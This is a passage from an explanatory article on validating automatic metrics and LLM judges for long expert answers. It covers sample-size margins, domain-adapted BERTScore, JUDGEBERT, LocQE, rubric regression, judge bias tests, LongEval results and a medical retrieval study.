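| 400 | 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | $2,600 |
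| 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.62 | $10,400 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. A hundred pairs are enough to identify a metric with an accuracy of 0.75, but not to distinguish one at 0.58 from one at 0.62.

The comparison with the length rule can be more precise, because both methods score the same pairs. Suppose the metric alone is right on $b$ of $n$ pairs and the length rule alone is right on $c$. The difference in accuracy and its 95% margin are

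$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

If $n = 400$, $b = 60$ and $c = 30$, the metric leads by 0.075, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.12. Pairs that both methods get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the lead.

Trying many metrics on a small sample can also make the best one look more accurate than it is. If ten metrics score 100 pairs independently and at random, the best of them will have an accuracy of about 0.58 on average. A team should therefore choose a metric on one half of its sample and report the accuracy from the other half.

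Simple metrics belong in the comparison too. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) describes an earlier study of 57 clinician-annotated medical notes. The three best metrics were BERTScore, METEOR (which matches words) and edit distance (which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other). However, 57 notes are too few to separate metrics that perform similarly.

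A metric is worth keeping if it clearly beats the length rule and comes close enough to the experts' level of agreement for the decision at hand. More errors are acceptable when comparing two systems over 2,000 questions than when rejecting single answers in a medical service. If the metric beats the length rule but still makes too many mistakes, the pairs it got wrong may show how to repair it. Truncated texts need a longer input limit, content missing from the references needs more references, and unfamiliar terms need a different encoder. A metric that can't beat the length rule should be replaced unless its failure has a similarly simple cause.

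### Changing BERTScore's encoder

BERTScore can be adapted to a new domain without human ratings by using an encoder trained on text from that domain. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (Datta, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for summaries of Indian court judgments. Its metric, InLegal-BERTScore, uses InLegalBERT, an encoder trained on Indian judgments and statutes.

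Datta and colleagues did not compare InLegal-BERTScore with human ratings. One law graduate rated 40 summaries of ten judgments, but only to compare the summarisation models. For English, the graduate preferred a version of the Gemma model with extra legal training to one without it. The preferred version also scored higher on InLegal-BERTScore (70.3 versus 67.2), but it scored higher on ROUGE-2 too (32.0 versus 28.2), so this agreement doesn't show that the legal encoder helped. They also don't report ordinary BERTScore for the English summaries.

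GPT-4 had the lowest ROUGE-2 score of seven systems but the third-highest InLegal-BERTScore. The references quote long passages from the judgments, which favours systems that copy, so ROUGE-2 may have underrated GPT-4. But the expert didn't rate GPT-4's summaries, so it is unclear which metric was right. The references average about 750 words, while BERT encoders usually accept at most 512 tokens, so InLegal-BERTScore probably left out much of each summary.

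The better evidence for further training a metric's encoder on text from the new domain comes from translation, where training on biomedical text improved BERTScore's agreement with human judgments. A team that already has expert preferences between pairs of answers can test this method with little extra work by scoring those pairs with both the original and the adapted encoder.

### Training a metric on expert ratings

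A new encoder may represent legal terms better, and training on ratings can also teach a metric which differences matter. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which are near-synonyms in everyday language. Under Quebec law, however, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping the words can change what an insurance contract covers.

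Beauchemin and colleagues took 297 passages from French-language insurance forms and had GPT-4 simplify them. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification kept the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. The students first placed each simplification in a broad band, then subtracted a point for each invention, omission, inconsistency or confusion. The researchers trained a French language model to predict the average rating and tested it on the 30% of passages they had held out, repeating this with ten random splits.

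JUDGEBERT, which had an annotation budget of $5,000, had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore, the best of the other metrics. This suggests a few hundred ratings can be enough to train a useful metric for a narrow task. In translation, COMET likewise gained more from its first thousand biomedical ratings than from the next five thousand.

The size of JUDGEBERT's lead is less certain. Most of the competing metrics used English models on French text, as Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge. The students' ratings also agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two students often differed from the other three, and averaging the ratings removes only some of that noise. JUDGEBERT also reportedly never scored a test passage above its human rating, which is odd because a model trained to predict ratings would normally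 be too high about as often as too low.

The correlation to cite is 0.74, because the paper's higher figure of 0.97 comes from a test that added identical sentence pairs, which should score 100%, and unrelated pairs, which should score 0%. BERTScore reached 0.94 on that test.

JUDGEBERT hasn't been shown to work outside insurance, and it measures whether a simplified text keeps the meaning of the original. A metric for long answers would need to be trained on ratings of answers to give credit to one like Candidate C.

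### Learning from corrections

Some organisations have no ratings but many drafts that people have corrected. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) used such corrections in *LocQE* to adapt COMETKiwi, a translation metric that doesn't use a reference, for localisation. Localisation is the translation of material such as software menus and product listings for other markets.

Each correction gave two kinds of training data. One was a preference for the edited version over the machine's draft. The other was an artificial score for the draft, based mainly on how many character sequences and words it shared with the edited version. For the preferences, training reduced the loss

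$$\max\big(0,\; 0.02 - (S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{draft}})\big)$$

where $S$ is the metric's score. The loss is zero once the edited version leads by at least 0.02. For the artificial scores, training reduced the squared error.

When trained on 10,000 artificial scores and 5,000 preferences from the company's own data, the adapted metric chose the edited version more often. Training with preferences, alone or combined with scores, improved results by 6.1 to 13.8 percentage points across that data and a public dataset.

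Both kinds of data were necessary. Training on preferences alone compressed the model's scores into a range about twice as wide as the 0.02 margin, which made translations of different texts hard to compare. Training on artificial scores alone made the model worse at choosing the edited version on the company's data.

Rare errors needed separate treatment. On pairs that differed only in details such as a long number or a special space, the adapted metric chose correctly 64% of the time on company data and 46% on public data. Adding 5,000 constructed examples raised these rates to 90% and 86%, but somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary corrections.

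Doctors and lawyers who correct drafted answers produce similar data, so the method could be adapted to long answers, though the evidence so far covers short translation segments. If experts mostly correct answers by adding missing material, the metric may learn to prefer longer answers, which is another reason to compare it with the length rule.

### Judges, required points and rubrics

An LLM judge that is given the reference is the easiest replacement, since it can accept a paraphrase and still reject a wrong number. But it may mark correct content as an error if that content isn't in the reference.

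A list of required points can reduce that problem. Experts write down what a good answer should contain, and a judge marks each point as present, missing or contradicted. For the bread question, the list might include recrystallising starch and moisture moving to the crust. Candidates B and C would each cover one point, while Candidate A would contradict one. Writing the list takes expert time, and the judge can still apply it too strictly. In the Colombian law benchmark, a judge using such lists ranked the models much as the legal team did but greatly underestimated how many answers a lawyer could use.

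Rubrics instead score general qualities such as coherence or completeness. The simple statistical model that Jahan and colleagues compared with LLM judges uses nine of them. They fitted this model, a logistic regression, to a sample of their 1.3 million pairs of answers, which cover about 300,000 questions. With $f_k$ for an answer's score on rubric $k$ and $w_k$ for that rubric's weight, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

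$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} \qquad\qquad z = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\,\big(f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big)$$

| Rubric | Weight | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | LLM |
| Completeness | 0.41 | LLM |
| Conciseness | 0.17 | Word statistics |
| Use of examples | 0.12 | LLM |
| Fluency | 0.09 | LLM |
| Factuality | 0.05 | Automatic claim checker using an LLM |
| Specificity | 0.04 | Small trained classifier |
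| Grammar | −0.04 | Grammar checker |
| Relevance | −0.31 | LLM |

The model predicted 68.3% of preferences correctly, compared with 68.3% to 69.4% for three LLM judges. Giving the best judge, GPT-4o, the definitions of the nine rubrics raised its accuracy only to 69.8%. Unlike a judge's verdict, the formula shows how much weight each score gets. But an LLM assigned the two scores with the largest weights, so the model still depends on LLMs.

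The low weight on factuality is a concern in medicine and law. If two answers differ only by one point on coherence, the more coherent one has a 64% chance of being preferred, compared with only 51% for a one-point lead on factuality. The claim checker may be unreliable, but the source of the preferences probably matters too. About 70% of the sampled pairs come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset infers a preference when a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one. Those voters may never have compared the two answers, and many couldn't have checked the facts. Preferences from experts in a specialist field might produce very different weights.

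Jahan and colleagues also tested the judges for bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed accuracy by +0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, −2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −1.7 for Llama 4 Scout. These figures can understate the problem, because verdicts that change from right to wrong cancel out those that change from wrong to right. Counting the changed verdicts would be a better test. A team can also run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

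When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Gemini's split was 248 to 184. Llama's was 232 to 199, which chance could explain. The judges also gave circular verdicts, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in 4.7% of the tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama and 15.3% for Gemini. Newer judges may do better, but they also need to be checked for circular verdicts and a preference for longer answers.

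An LLM judge therefore has to pass the same test in the new domain as a metric. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a statistical test for deciding whether an LLM can replace human annotators, using a modest annotated sample. It was designed for data in which the same people annotate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, which helps when few experts are available. It repeatedly draws a panel of human annotations for each item, replaces one of them with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 items are often enough, but a judge that passes on contracts still needs testing on medical answers.

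### Detecting changes between versions

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore can still help a developer detect changes between versions of one system. If the questions, references and settings stay the same, a sudden drop in scores may be caused by truncated answers, answers in the wrong language or a failed document search. The developer can also use the previous version's answers as references, and low scores will then identify the answers that changed most, which someone should read. People still have to judge whether those answers improved, because the metric shows only that they changed.

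Small differences in a metric's score may be noise. Yang and Wu (2026, *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG*) submitted two runs with the same effective settings to LongEval, a competition in scientific question answering. Their ROUGE-L scores were 0.147 and 0.155. Six of the seven other runs scored between 0.155 and 0.160, so their ROUGE-L scores are not a good reason to prefer any of them. The seventh scored 0.167, which beat the better duplicate by more than the 0.008 gap between the duplicates, but it covered less of the required information than either duplicate. One repeated run gives only a rough estimate of the noise, so developers should repeat the unchanged version several times.

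### Ranking scientific answers at LongEval

LongEval gave every system 47 questions with ten candidate documents each. The organisers scored the answers against hidden references. ROUGE and BERTScore were the headline measures among 33 in total. The organisers also measured nugget coverage (the share of required points each answer covered) and the share of cited documents that were relevant. The table combines results from Yang and Wu and from *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*.

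| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Nugget coverage | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.308 | 0.904 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.443 | 1.000 |
| Yang and Wu's best overall run | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.975 |
| DS@GT, standard pipeline | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.210 | 0.766 |
| DS@GT, corrective pipeline | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.692 |
| Organisers' simple baseline | 0.082 | −0.118 | 0.124 | 0.200 |

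GPT-5.5 leads on both headline measures, but Claude Opus 4.7 covers far more of the required points. BERTScore's precision and recall help explain the difference. Claude's recall was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's (0.217 against 0.210), but its precision was much lower (0.097 against 0.242). Claude's F1 was lower because more of its text had no close match in the reference. That text could be padding or correct information that the reference lacks, and the score doesn't show which.

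The headline measures also give low scores to a system that declines to answer. The corrective pipeline declined when the passages it found didn't contain the answer, and the DS@GT team attributes the pipeline's lower ROUGE and BERTScore to this. Declining may be the right response to a scientific question when the evidence is inadequate, but a refusal has almost nothing in common with a written reference answer.

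An LLM judge doesn't settle the ranking either. Yang and Wu's judge, which used model-written references, gave its highest average mark to a different run from the one with the highest nugget coverage. The two runs differed by only 0.05 points on the judge's scale, which is too little to mean much over 47 questions.

The organisers' baseline comes last on all four measures, which supports the conclusion that it is worse than the other systems. The results don't establish whether GPT-5.5 or Claude answers scientific questions better. Experts would need to compare the two sets of answers to determine that.

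### Does retrieval help with medical questions?

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models answer medical questions better after retrieving documents. They used five models, four retrieval methods and four document collections, and found only small, inconsistent gains. Their main measure for the seven datasets with written answers was ROUGE-L.

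The largest average gain in ROUGE-L was 1.18 points out of 100, for Llama 3.1 8B with abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. According to the study's text, BERTScore rose by less than 0.7 points for every model, but its table shows a gain of 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains look small, but other results in the study suggest that the metrics respond weakly to any improvement.

| Change | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | Gain |
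|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, adding PubMed retrieval | 13.06 | 14.24 | 1.18 |
| Llama, from 8B to 70B without retrieval | 13.06 | 14.22 | 1.16 |
| Qwen 7B, adding PubMed retrieval | 12.91 | 13.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, from 7B to 72B without retrieval | 12.91 | 13.56 | 0.65 |

Retrieval raised ROUGE-L about as much as switching to a model roughly ten times the size. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than retrieval, but these scores don't support that conclusion for written answers. Either both changes help only slightly, or ROUGE-L misses much of the benefit. For example, if retrieval corrected a single dose in a long answer, ROUGE-L would barely change.

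The average also hides differences between datasets. On BioASQ, whose expert answers draw on PubMed, retrieval from PubMed raised Llama 70B's ROUGE-L from 21.9 to 29.0. The answers may have become more accurate, or only closer to the wording of the abstracts. MeQSum contains patients' questions and shorter versions written by experts. If the study used the shortened questions as references, as its description suggests, ROUGE-L on this dataset compares an answer with a question.

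The multiple-choice results support the study's conclusion better because they don't depend on text similarity. Retrieval lowered Mistral 7B's average accuracy from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, and raised Llama 70B's by at most half a percentage point. Gains were also inconsistent in a separate test of 100 yes, no or maybe questions for which every method had found relevant documents. Llama 70B's accuracy rose from 41% to 66% with one method, then fell to 26% when the researchers added 20 unrelated documents. Neither Qwen model improved with any method, even without the unrelated documents.

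The study therefore shows that ordinary retrieval often fails to help these models with exam questions. For written answers, it shows only that retrieval had little average effect on similarity to the references. The answers already exist, so doctors could compare those written with and without retrieval. With 400 pairs, a preference of about 55% for either type of answer would be distinguishable from chance.
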